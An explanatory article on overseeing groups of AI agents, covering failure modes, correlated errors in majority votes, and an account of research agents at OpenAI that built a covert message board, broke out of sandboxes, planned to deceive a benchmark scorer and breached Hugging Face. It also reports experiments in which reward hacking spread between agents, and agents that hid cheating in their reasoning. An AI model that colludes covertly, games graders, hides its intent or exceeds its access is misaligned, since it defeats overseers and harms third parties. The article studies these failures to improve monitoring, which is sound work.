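# Monitoring groups of AI agents: agreement, communication networks and messages between models

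## Overseeing one agent and overseeing a group

Monitoring an AI agent means examining what it does during a task, so that people notice errors, misuse and unauthorised actions in time to respond. The simplest case is one agent with one task, but companies increasingly run agents in groups, where each member reads and acts on what the others produce. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), guidance for organisations from the Australian research body Gradient Institute, states that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". A group can go wrong even when every member, examined alone, appears to be doing its job.

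An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps towards a goal. The language model (the "LLM" of that title) is a neural network that has learned from very large quantities of text to predict what comes next. Software around the model turns its output into actions, such as a web search or a change to a file, and feeds the results back to it. The model uses those results to write its next step, and the loop repeats until the task ends. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. It is hard to describe agents without words like "plan" and "decide", but Reid and colleagues sensibly caution that an agent "plans" when it produces output that people would associate with planning if a person had produced it. The word implies nothing about the underlying mechanism.

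### A planner, two workers and a checker

Suppose a city's transport department asks four agents for a report on the cost of replacing forty diesel buses with electric ones. A planner divides the work. One worker looks up the price of the buses, and another estimates the cost of the chargers and electricity. A checker compares the draft with its sources and either passes it or sends it back. The planner is an orchestrator, an agent or program that assigns work to other agents and collects the results. Reid and colleagues treat a central orchestrator with specialised delegates as one of the standard arrangements. They note that the delegates generally do not see the whole task, and that any weakness in the orchestrator, such as dividing the work poorly, affects all the work that follows.

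Overseeing a single agent, such as the first worker, consists largely of examining its transcript, which records its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs. The inputs are the planner's instruction and the web pages the worker opens. Any of these may be out of date or contain text meant to divert the worker. The reasoning is its chain of thought, the text a model writes before it acts or answers. An overseer might read there that the worker found no current price and settled for one from 2022. The tool calls show which searches it ran and which files it opened, and so whether it stayed within its permissions. The output is the price it hands over, with a citation. Examining these parts reveals many faults. For instance, if the worker invented the price, no tool call will have returned that number.

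A monitor is a person, program or model that examines agents' activity and raises alerts. It can review actions before they take effect, when it can still block them, or review the finished transcript, when it has more information but can no longer prevent anything.

When the worker is back in the group, all four agents probably run on the same model. If that model tends to overlook footnotes in price tables, the worker and the checker can make the same mistake. Say the manufacturer's catalogue gives the price of a bus and adds in a footnote that the battery costs extra. The worker reports the price without the battery. The checker opens the same catalogue, overlooks the same footnote and passes the draft. The checker's approval is then very weak evidence that the price is right, and the more strongly the two agents' errors correlate, the weaker that evidence is.

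Messages between agents can also fail, even when each agent's reading of a message is reasonable by itself. The worker tells the planner that the price is "confirmed", meaning that it is listed in the catalogue. The planner takes this to mean that the manufacturer has agreed to the price, and drops a warning from the final text.

Dividing the work creates a different problem. The depot needs building work before anyone can install chargers. The first worker leaves the cost of this building work to the second, whose subject is charging. The second omits it because its instructions mention only equipment and electricity. The final report is therefore missing a large sum, although neither worker has written anything false.

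Influence is harder to see than any of these. The second worker needs to know how much electricity a bus uses per kilometre, finds nothing, and puts a guess into a notes file that both workers can open. The first worker copies the number into its own section. Later the second worker sees the number in that section and marks its guess as supported. The second worker's transcript shows an estimate followed by apparent confirmation, while the first worker's shows a figure from another worker. Only someone who compares the two transcripts will discover that the number's only source is a guess.

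A patient person can do that with four agents, which make only six pairs. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group's size. CBS News reports in *What is an "AI swarm"* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents were behind the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. A group of 1,200 has 719,400 pairs. Most pairs in a large group may never exchange a message, but an overseer has to find out which ones did.

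### Ecosystems, owners and the comparison with ecology

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose behaviour depends on one another's outputs, such as the bus team. Ten thousand agents that each answer a single customer's letter and never read each other's replies do not form one. An agent ecosystem is a population of interacting agents whose collective behaviour does not appear in any single agent's record, and it often has no single owner. The circular electricity figure is a small example of such behaviour, so teams and ecosystems differ partly in size. Newspapers prefer the term "swarm", which is narrower. CBS News defines it as a group of AIs that work together to accomplish a shared goal, whereas the members of an ecosystem need not share one.

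Ownership matters more to an overseer than size does. Reid and colleagues confine their guidance to what they call governed settings, where one organisation controls how all the agents are configured and deployed. These agents share infrastructure, follow the same rules on access and resources, and deal only with authenticated participants. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a small-scale example in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine agents worked in parallel on a problem in AI safety research, ran experiments and shared their findings through a common forum. Over 800 cumulative hours they closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, whereas two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. Such results explain why laboratories want groups of agents. Having one owner also makes such a group easier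 to oversee, because the owner can keep every transcript and forum post and can stop all the agents.

In an open population, the agents act for many principals. Suppose the transport department's planner negotiates with the bus manufacturer's agent. The department can read its own agent's transcript and the messages between the two agents, but it has no right to see the other agent's reasoning or instructions and cannot switch that agent off. Reid and colleagues write that such populations may lack shared communication protocols, coordinated oversight, and compatible objectives, and they leave this case to future work.

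Having a single owner does not guarantee that anyone has looked at the agents as a group. Reid and colleagues describe a company whose personnel, finance and IT departments each deploy an agent into the same environment. These agents start without full knowledge of one another and have to discover and negotiate with their counterparts. The company is entitled to all the transcripts, but perhaps no one there has the job of reading them together.

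Comparing a group of AI agents to an ecosystem is partly useful. Ecologists study populations through the relations among their members, which is also the right approach to groups of agents, and they know that one disease can destroy a field planted with a single crop. David Scott Krueger, an AI safety researcher whom CBS News interviewed, prefers the comparison to a bee colony, where the insects divide up tasks without orders from the queen. This fits agents that coordinate without a central controller, but it fits poorly when agents have conflicting assignments, because bees in one hive work toward the same end.

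The comparison with ecology misleads in other ways, most of which should encourage an overseer. An operator can copy an agent, stop it and log what it does. Because agents can be copied, a thousand of them may share one set of habits, which is worse than any natural monoculture. But copying also allows experiments that no ecologist can perform. An operator can restart the same group from the same point, remove a single message and see what changes, repeating the test several times because a model's output varies from run to run. The operator can also stop agents in the middle of a task if something goes wrong. Logs record what each agent read and wrote, whereas an ecologist has to rely on samples and inference. All of these powers belong to whoever runs the agents. An outsider monitoring an open population has far fewer of them and is in a position much closer to the ecologist's.

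### Six ways in which a governed group fails

Even within one organisation, Reid and colleagues find six failure modes that deserve attention.

- Cascading reliability failures occur when one agent makes an unpredictable mistake and the others build on it uncritically, as when a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units as 105K and the purchasing agent orders materials for the larger number.
- Inter-agent communication failures occur when agents misread, lose or endlessly repeat information that they pass to one another.
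- Monoculture collapse occurs when agents built on the same or similar models fail together on the same inputs.
- Conformity bias leads agents to reinforce one another's errors where they should evaluate them independently, so that a consensus grows around a claim in which no agent had much confidence to begin with.
- Deficient theory of mind is the failure of an agent to allow for what other agents know, want or are about to do.
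- Mixed motive dynamics arise when each agent pursues its own assignment sensibly and the organisation as a whole ends up worse off.

Only the first of these also threatens an agent that works alone. Monoculture collapse and conformity bias are easy to confuse because both end with several agents agreeing on something false, but they need different remedies. Conformity bias comes from contact between agents, so an operator can reduce it by keeping them apart until each has answered. This doesn't fix monoculture collapse, which comes from the choice of model and affects even agents that have never exchanged a message.

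Reid and colleagues illustrate each failure with an invented case, so their list is more useful as a guide to what to look for than as evidence of how often these failures happen. It also reflects their judgement in July 2025 that most of the risk to organisations came from agents that were not capable enough, so it gives less space to deception. They do not claim that groups are always worse than single agents. They note that several agents can correct individual errors by voting or having their answers averaged, much as an ensemble of statistical models does.

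### The size of agent groups in late 2026

The best figures come from the AI laboratories, which have an interest in how the figures look, and outsiders mostly cannot check them. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026, as Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A monitor screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 in the month. A separate system reads the transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents cost $2,400 at list prices in October, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). The Russian technology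 site iXBT, which summarised that update in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that by the middle of the month more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once and over a tenth ran at least sixteen. Some of those agents will have been started by other agents, since OpenAI included such sub-agents in the earlier figures it published in September, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* explains. People cannot read everything these agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even a non-technical employee would need half the working week to read all the output of their own agents. Counts of agents running at the same time also do not show how many of them interact, and 30,000 agents on separate errands would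 be much easier to oversee than a few hundred that write to each other.

### Agreement, topology and messages

An overseer who cannot read everything has to choose what to examine, and a group offers three things that a lone agent does not.

Agreement is the easiest to observe because it requires only the agents' answers. If both workers and the checker in the bus example arrive at the same price, whether the department should treat that as a reason to believe the price depends on how the agents came to agree, which their answers alone don't show.

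Topology is the network of agents and the links through which they influence one another. An overseer can learn something about it from a log of who wrote to whom and when, without reading the messages. In the bus team, the two workers were supposed to report only to the planner, but the shared notes file also linked them directly. The bad figure passed between them through that link, which nobody had designed.

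The messages themselves hold the most information and take the most work to examine. An audit has to establish who said what and what effect it had. The effect is the difficult part, because an agent may receive a message and act no differently. Reid and colleagues warn that messages may also become unintelligible to human supervisors if agents that communicate only with each other adapt their language over time for efficiency or influence.

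## Is it enough to watch each agent? The OpenAI–Hugging Face case

Collecting and comparing the answers, links and messages of a whole group takes a lot of work. An operator could put the same work into reading each agent's transcript more carefully, and that would be the better choice if careful reading of single transcripts caught everything that matters. The argument that it doesn't runs as follows:

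1. Some harms lie in a combination of acts, each of which the rules permit.
2. Agents behave differently once they receive messages or finished work from other agents.
3. Monitors that judge each transcript alone will therefore miss some harms and catch others late.

Combinations of permitted acts would explain why watching each agent separately misses some misbehavior, because no single transcript contains anything objectionable. If agents also influence each other, that would explain why some misbehavior is caught late, because a transcript in which one agent starts to misbehave doesn't show which others have picked up the same idea. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the largest real test of this argument, but it supports the argument less directly than its scale suggests.

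### Three permitted answers that identify a person

Suppose a company with 2,000 employees is investigating a harassment complaint and has promised the complainant anonymity. Three agents answer questions from staff: one covers offices, another recruitment and the third working hours. Each agent may reveal a fact about the complainant if at least 50 employees share it. Over a week, a manager questions all three. The offices agent replies that the complaint came from Leeds, where 60 people work. The recruitment agent replies that the complainant joined in 2019, as 150 employees did. The working-hours agent replies that the complainant works part time, like 200 others. Only one part-time employee in Leeds joined in 2019, so the manager now knows who complained.

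Each transcript shows an agent that checked the rule and followed it. A monitor that reads only one transcript, however capable, has no grounds for an alert because the other two facts aren't in it. So harms that no single transcript reveals can certainly exist.

The company could prevent this one in two ways. A monitor could keep a running list of every fact that any agent has released and block the reply that completes the identification. It would still examine one reply at a time, but the shared list would make it a group monitor. Or the company could forbid its agents to say anything about the complainant, which is a stricter rule for individual agents and needs no group monitor. The stricter rule probably takes less work if somebody has foreseen the combination, but there are quickly too many combinations to foresee. Twenty agents that may each release ten facts can produce 1.14 million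 combinations of three facts from three different agents.

This example is invented, and there is little evidence of how often such harms occur in practice. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack concludes that agents can combine vulnerabilities, credentials and permissions into routes of attack that nobody notices when assessing each weakness separately. That lesson is related, but it concerns weaknesses in a computer system. Most of the acts by which the agents exploited those weaknesses were forbidden on their own.

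### A colleague's accepted shortcut

There is much better evidence that agents influence one another, because experimenters can control what an agent sees. The most striking figures come from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a preprint by a researcher at Harvard Business School. Vaid gave coding agents programming problems that each included a test only a wrong answer could pass. The agents were told not to tamper with the tests or write special cases for their inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents that made the faulty test pass anyway were reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn a passing score.

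Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed 408 agents, all running on the same OpenAI model, in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. After each round, software listed every teammate's code in a file the whole team could open, and labelled the code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in this file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

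These two percentages probably overstate the effect of seeing a cheat, because nobody assigned agents to see one. Records contained cheats only when a team member had already cheated, and those teams may have had more tempting problems. In a cleaner test, Vaid fixed in advance how many accepted cheats the record contained. Going from no cheats to one raised cheating from 44% to 96% with the same model, and from 9% to 86% with an older one, gpt-4.1.

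The 44% is far above the 7% for agents working alone, and Vaid found that the difference was largely due to one sentence, which told teams that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, although they saw no teammate's work. When team agents saw an empty record and did not receive the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. Some of the apparent group influence therefore came from a badly worded instruction.

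In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated too. To stop the spread, an operator would have to do more than review submissions: they would also need to know which agents had seen the rejected code, or remove it from the record. Vaid has not yet tested whether removal works.

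The cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12%. In this setting, the cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

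*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested a larger mix of models and found that peers had a more modest influence. The study ran 420 teams, each with three agents and a scripted teammate, on coding tasks that were also impossible to complete honestly. The teammate either posted in the team chat that it had cheated and that everyone did so, posted that it had reported the problem honestly, or stayed silent. When the teammate stayed silent, 62.9% of agents cheated. The rate rose only to 66.2% when the teammate said it had cheated, and fell to 55.7% when it said it had reported the problem.

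The averages hide large differences between the seven models. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, cheating rose from 78.3% to 98.3% after the confession and fell to 45% after the honest message. The two Claude models never cheated, and Vaid likewise found that Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A message can only change an agent's behaviour if the agent reads it before settling on an approach, and GPT-5.6 Sol's agents never read the teammate's message. They always cheated, and in 86% of their runs the first version of the code already passed the faulty test before the teammate had posted anything.

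The two studies also differed in what the agents saw. Vaid's agents saw working code labelled as approved, whereas those of Ozer and colleagues read a short chat message about somebody else's task. In one of Vaid's experiments, the cheater's endorsement of its own shortcut in the team chat added nothing to the effect of the code itself. With the endorsement, 53 of 84 agents cheated, and without it, 54 of 84 did. A warning from an honest agent cut the number to 18. Endorsing a shortcut seems to matter less than providing a worked example, especially one that the system has accepted.

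The experiments are strong evidence that some models behave differently in groups, and that testing one agent alone can be a poor guide to what the same model will do in a team. The evidence is narrow, since every task was a programming problem with a broken test. The experiments also don't show that agents' influence on each other defeats monitoring of individual agents. Each cheat was visible in the cheater's own code, and Vaid's software found nearly all its candidates from the code and the test results. The worry is that a habit could pass from one agent to the next faster than people respond to the first alert, in which case the response would come too late even if every transcript were readable.

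### From the first notes to recognition, May to July 2026

OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computing environments without direct access to the internet, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server that ran a product called Artifactory. Many of them used the same credentials for the server, and it did not keep their activity separate. As a result, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could leave things there for one another.

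On May 12, during a training run, an agent needed a database file it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note on the server asking for it. The next day other agents began to find such notes and write their own, and over time the notes became a message board. At this stage the agents were using credentials OpenAI had given them and had not broken into anything.

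By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. At about the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say whom the team told or what anyone did about it.

A month later, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the server. ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI runs it with some safeguards switched off to see the most a model can do. On June 27 a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and recognised that its agents were using the server as an improvised message board and a way into the network. The on-call response staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

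The agents kept going, and their traffic brought the server down late on July 4. After another alert on July 5, responders this time found that somebody had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over two days OpenAI blocked the vulnerable functions and withdrew the shared credentials from new research workloads. It also started a fresh copy of the server, which erased the old messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders of incident detection and response either did not yet know that the message board existed or did not understand why it mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

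On July 8 the agents built a new board. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration among agents. Part of that training had taken place while the earlier board was in use, so although rebuilding the server had removed the messages, the model kept what it had learned. OpenAI later found that in one of the training runs that produced the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, while the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

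On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online and posted them to the board. Early on July 11, agents extracted the first internal information from Hugging Face's systems. By July 13, they had run their own code on 41 of its production workers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no alert during those days.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. On July 17 OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's package server, and staff began to stop the evaluation about five and a half hours later. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced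 two of those credentials while responding to the attack, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. By then 69 days had passed since the first note and nine since the first successful intrusion.

### What the agents did on the board

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found during six days at the company. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They were not paid, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. Their numbers are estimates because their records were not quite complete and AI agents did most of the reading.

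Roughly 1,200 agents used the main board between July 8 and July 13 and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. CBS News gave the number of attackers as 1,200, but that is the number of agents on the board. Three hours after the board's first message, 53 agents had already posted 1,188 times. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began went on to join it.

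Most of the activity was aimed at getting past a transcript check that OpenAI had never implemented. Many of the agents had worked out how to generate the answer that would count as success on any ExploitGym task. They could have passed by submitting it, but they had concluded from the published paper on the benchmark that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of finding out how it worked.

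One agent did a good deal of the organising. It joined about ten hours after the main board opened, took over the notes of the agent that had founded the board, and set up several lines of research into deceiving the scorer. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods, with the share falling from closer to 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11. Its influence went further than these figures suggest, because agents that accepted its assignments passed parts of them on. In 9 of 30 randomly sampled transcripts, the agent had at some point received work that derived from this organiser. Still, other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face, so finding and stopping this organiser on July 11 would probably not have ended the attack.

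Some of the agents' actions make little sense without their messages. Several agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of completing their task, because the results would be useful to others. Agents acting as recruiters looked for those with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Someone who read only a volunteer's actions would see an agent wrecking its own work, but would miss that other agents had asked it to and that any benefit went to them.

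Another pattern is visible only across many runs. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has solved in OpenAI's tests. Those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. OpenAI considers the hard tasks a significant reason why agents began to probe their sandboxes. An overseer can learn very little from one failed run, since agents fail for many reasons. With a list of tasks that every agent fails, OpenAI would have known where to look for trouble before reading any messages.

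It is harder to establish whether the messages turned well-behaved agents into attackers. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The classifiers tagged 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers (an agent could have several motives). So nearly all the agents had a reason connected with their own task, and the board gave them the means. Agents usually found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, and there was no comparison group to show how many would have attacked Hugging Face without it. The controlled experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than the incident, even though their stakes were trivial.

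### Every harmful act appears in some transcript

The attack is a questionable argument for monitoring groups, because a competent monitor watching just one of the agents involved could have raised the alarm without knowing that any other agent existed. The agents broke out of a sandbox, used other people's credentials and ran commands on another company's machines. Each of these acts was forbidden, unlike the three innocent answers about the complainant in Leeds, and each left a trace in the transcript of the agent that committed it.

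The agents' chains of thought strengthen the objection, because a monitor would have needed almost no interpretation to understand some of the passages. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". A few hesitated on ethical grounds, and at least one decided not to take part.

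OpenAI claims that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring had been running, it would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Its other safeguards also work on individual agents. The company tested a system that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. In a new evaluation, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

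These claims fit the transcripts, but they are OpenAI's own and retrospective. OpenAI studied the incident closely and says that hindsight made its reviews of past runs better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the monitor benefited from the same lessons, testing it on the same incident overstates its performance. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters when tens of thousands of agents are running at once, as they were in July. A monitor that flags everything would also have flagged the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not settle the question, because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the scope of their investigation and they had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out.

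Alerting the security team doesn't stop anything by itself. The June 27 alert reached people two weeks before the breach. They correctly identified the message board but let the run continue. An extra day's notice in July would have helped only if staff had treated the alert as a reason to stop. They did so on July 19, and stopping took hours, so a day might well have been enough. But that depends as much on a change in how people respond as on the monitor.

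The claim also depends on agents writing down what they are doing. The models in this incident were very explicit, even about their attempts to deceive the automated scorer, but that may not last. Vaid cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) that added a monitor of this kind to the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating but hid their intent in their written reasoning. If chains of thought become less revealing, evidence from outside the transcript, including the traffic between agents, will be more useful than it was in July.

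### Monitoring or escalation?

Poor escalation accounts for most of the lost time. OpenAI's staff saw an important part of the problem three times. They noticed the board in May and again in June, and the July outage led them to a server that agents had taken over. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. After the outage, the company repaired the server as it would after any intrusion, closing the hole and revoking the credentials. The repair did not address the agents' readiness to organise through whatever they could write to, which was at least as important as the flaw in the server, and they started again about a day after evaluations resumed.

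Monitoring of individual agents was also missing where it was most needed. OpenAI had monitored chains of thought for some time, but mainly those of the coding agents its own employees used. Research workloads, including evaluations such as ExploitGym, had received less attention. This best explains why nobody raised the alarm between July 8 and July 13, when hundreds of agents were writing openly about an attack. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* similarly argues that the operators did not sufficiently monitor agents for unauthorised activity. Recorded Future is a security company and has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI's own account supports the point.

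The argument that OpenAI needed a group monitor is stronger for detecting the problem early than for detecting the attack at all. The note of May 12 was a request for a file, written with valid credentials. A monitor reading only that transcript might reasonably have let it pass or logged it among many other small oddities. Notes from many supposedly isolated agents, each answering the others, are much harder to dismiss. OpenAI could have found them by checking the package server for signs that agents in separate sandboxes were reading what others had written there. That check requires no judgement about anyone's intentions, and it would have worked in May, before the agents had learned to break into anything. This exchange of notes is the closest the incident comes to a harm made up of permitted acts.

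A view of the whole group also helps responders clean up. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model came across material that the earlier attackers had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the original agents would not have prevented this. The next day, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Vaid's reviewer had the same problem with leftover material on a small scale, when agents copied rejected code that nobody had removed from the record.

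The incident mainly shows an organisation that did not act on what it saw and was not reading its agents' reasoning where the danger arose. Better escalation in June, or better monitoring of individual agents in July, might have prevented the breach. Group-level monitoring would have given an earlier and simpler warning, and would have made it harder to mistake connected events for separate technical faults. The case therefore gives real support to the conclusion that individual monitors catch some harms late, but almost none to the conclusion that they miss some harms altogether. The evidence for the latter is still mainly examples like the one from Leeds.

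### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), lists communication through unauthorised channels first among the things the agents did wrong. That is a considerable change from early July, when incident managers did not know about the board or did not know it was important. The plan OpenAI published on August 26 covers network security, training and monitoring, and much of it concerns how quickly people respond.

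OpenAI is extending chain-of-thought monitoring to training and evaluation, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. Staff should be notified within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas on June 27 the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't respond, and on tools to halt all workloads of a given type across the company.

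The most relevant item for overseeing groups is a new set of escalation triggers. OpenAI intends to define which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each level of severity requires. Its examples include unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs. Under such a rule, discovering a message board would count as an incident even if the agents had not yet broken into anything. The company also plans to decide in advance who may pause a run, and to train models to resist messages from unverified channels.

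A trigger works only if something detects the coordination. OpenAI lists deception, cheating, sabotage and circumventing safeguards among the signs its chain-of-thought monitors look for, and a monitor can look for all of these in one agent at a time. The list is not exhaustive, and the monitors do examine sequences of activity, but OpenAI does not describe a monitor that compares what different agents are doing. If two agents exchange notes and neither mentions in its reasoning that this is forbidden, it is unclear what would activate a trigger. As of August 26, OpenAI was still developing the framework for these triggers.

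## What agreement among agents proves

An operator who can't read every transcript can have agents check one another's work and look only at whether they agree. A consensus check is a rule that accepts an output or action only if enough agents agree on it. It may require a majority of nine votes or one reviewer's approval, as when the checker in the bus example approves the worker's draft.

An operator can see whether agents agree, meaning that they give the same answer, but wants to know whether that answer is accurate. Whether agreement is good evidence of accuracy depends on whether the agents err independently, meaning that learning one is wrong doesn't change the probability that the other is wrong. Agreement alone can't show that errors are independent. Two independent agents that are each right 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of yes-or-no questions, because both are usually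 right, while two copies that make identical mistakes will agree on all of them, however inaccurate they are.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It concerns a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of choosing correctly, that this probability is above one half, and that the voters err independently. Leaving aside ties, a larger group is then more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, so the best group size is one.

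Suppose the transport department collects price catalogues from many manufacturers. For each catalogue, nine agents vote on whether the listed price includes the battery, and each agent is wrong 20% of the time. The majority is wrong when at least five agents err. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability 0.0196, or about 2% of the time. Under the same assumption, all nine are wrong with probability 0.2⁹, or about 0.0000005, and all nine are right with probability 0.8⁹, or about 0.134, so only about 4 in a million unanimous votes are wrong.

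### The same nine agents with a shared fault

Now suppose that in one catalogue out of ten the battery appears only in a footnote, and that the model behind all nine agents tends to overlook footnotes, so each agent errs on these catalogues with probability 0.9. To keep each agent's overall error rate at 20%, the probability of error on the other catalogues must be 0.122, since 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.122 = 0.2. An operator who tested the agents one at a time would find them as accurate as before.

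The majority is now much less accurate. On footnote catalogues it errs 99.9% of the time, and on the others 0.2% of the time. Its overall error is 0.1 × 0.999 + 0.9 × 0.002, or about 10%. For unanimous votes, the calculation is:

- all nine wrong: 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.039
- all nine right: 0.9 × 0.878⁹ = 0.278
- share of unanimous votes that are wrong: 0.039 / (0.039 + 0.278) = 0.12

A unanimous vote is therefore wrong about 12% of the time, which is about 30,000 times the rate calculated by assuming independence. It is also wrong slightly more often than the average vote. The table gives the chance that the majority is wrong for each possible split of the votes.

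| Vote | Share of votes with the shared fault | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 32% | 0.0004% | 12% |
| 8–1 | 39% | 0.006% | 10% |
| 7–2 | 21% | 0.1% | 8% |
| 6–3 | 7% | 1.5% | 7% |
| 5–4 | 2% | 20% | 16% |

When the agents share the fault, a 6–3 vote is more trustworthy than a unanimous one, because a footnote catalogue nearly always produces a lopsided vote for the wrong answer. Moderate disagreement is therefore a sign that the catalogue is an ordinary one.

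Increasing the number of agents from three to nine lowers the majority's error rate from 13.4% to 10.2%. No number of agents can bring it below 10%, the share of catalogues with the fault, because a larger group is more certain to be wrong about the footnotes.

The exact figures depend on how badly the shared fault misleads each agent. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) analyzes a similar model in which nine agents err 20% of the time even without the fault. If the fault raises each agent's error to 90%, unanimous votes are wrong 24% of the time and votes in general 12% of the time. If it raises the error only to 80%, unanimous votes are wrong 10% of the time, slightly less often than votes in general, so unanimity still adds very little evidence that an answer is correct.

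### The effective number of votes

A common way to adjust a group's size for shared errors is to compute its effective number of votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' errors. The correlation is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. In the catalogue example, two given agents are both wrong 9.4% of the time, whereas independent agents would both be wrong 4% of the time. Dividing the difference by 0.2 × 0.8 gives a correlation of 0.34. The nine votes are then equivalent to about 2.4 independent votes, and even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than three.

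The formula comes from the variance of the share of agents that are right. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this variance to explain why majority votes fail. The effective number is the number of independent agents whose share of right answers would vary as much from case to case as the real group's does. This makes it a reasonable guide to how reliable a majority vote is. The majority is wrong 10.4% of the time among three independent agents with 20% error, close to the 10.2% for the nine agents with the fault. But the effective number is a poor guide to how reliable unanimous answers are. Three independent agents are wrong 1.5% of the time when they all agree, compared with 12% for the nine agents.

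### How alike are different models' mistakes?

Even when agents use different models and don't influence each other, their errors may be correlated because they all rely on the same flawed document, as Krishnamaneni emphasises. If the manufacturer printed the wrong price, nine unrelated models will all copy it.

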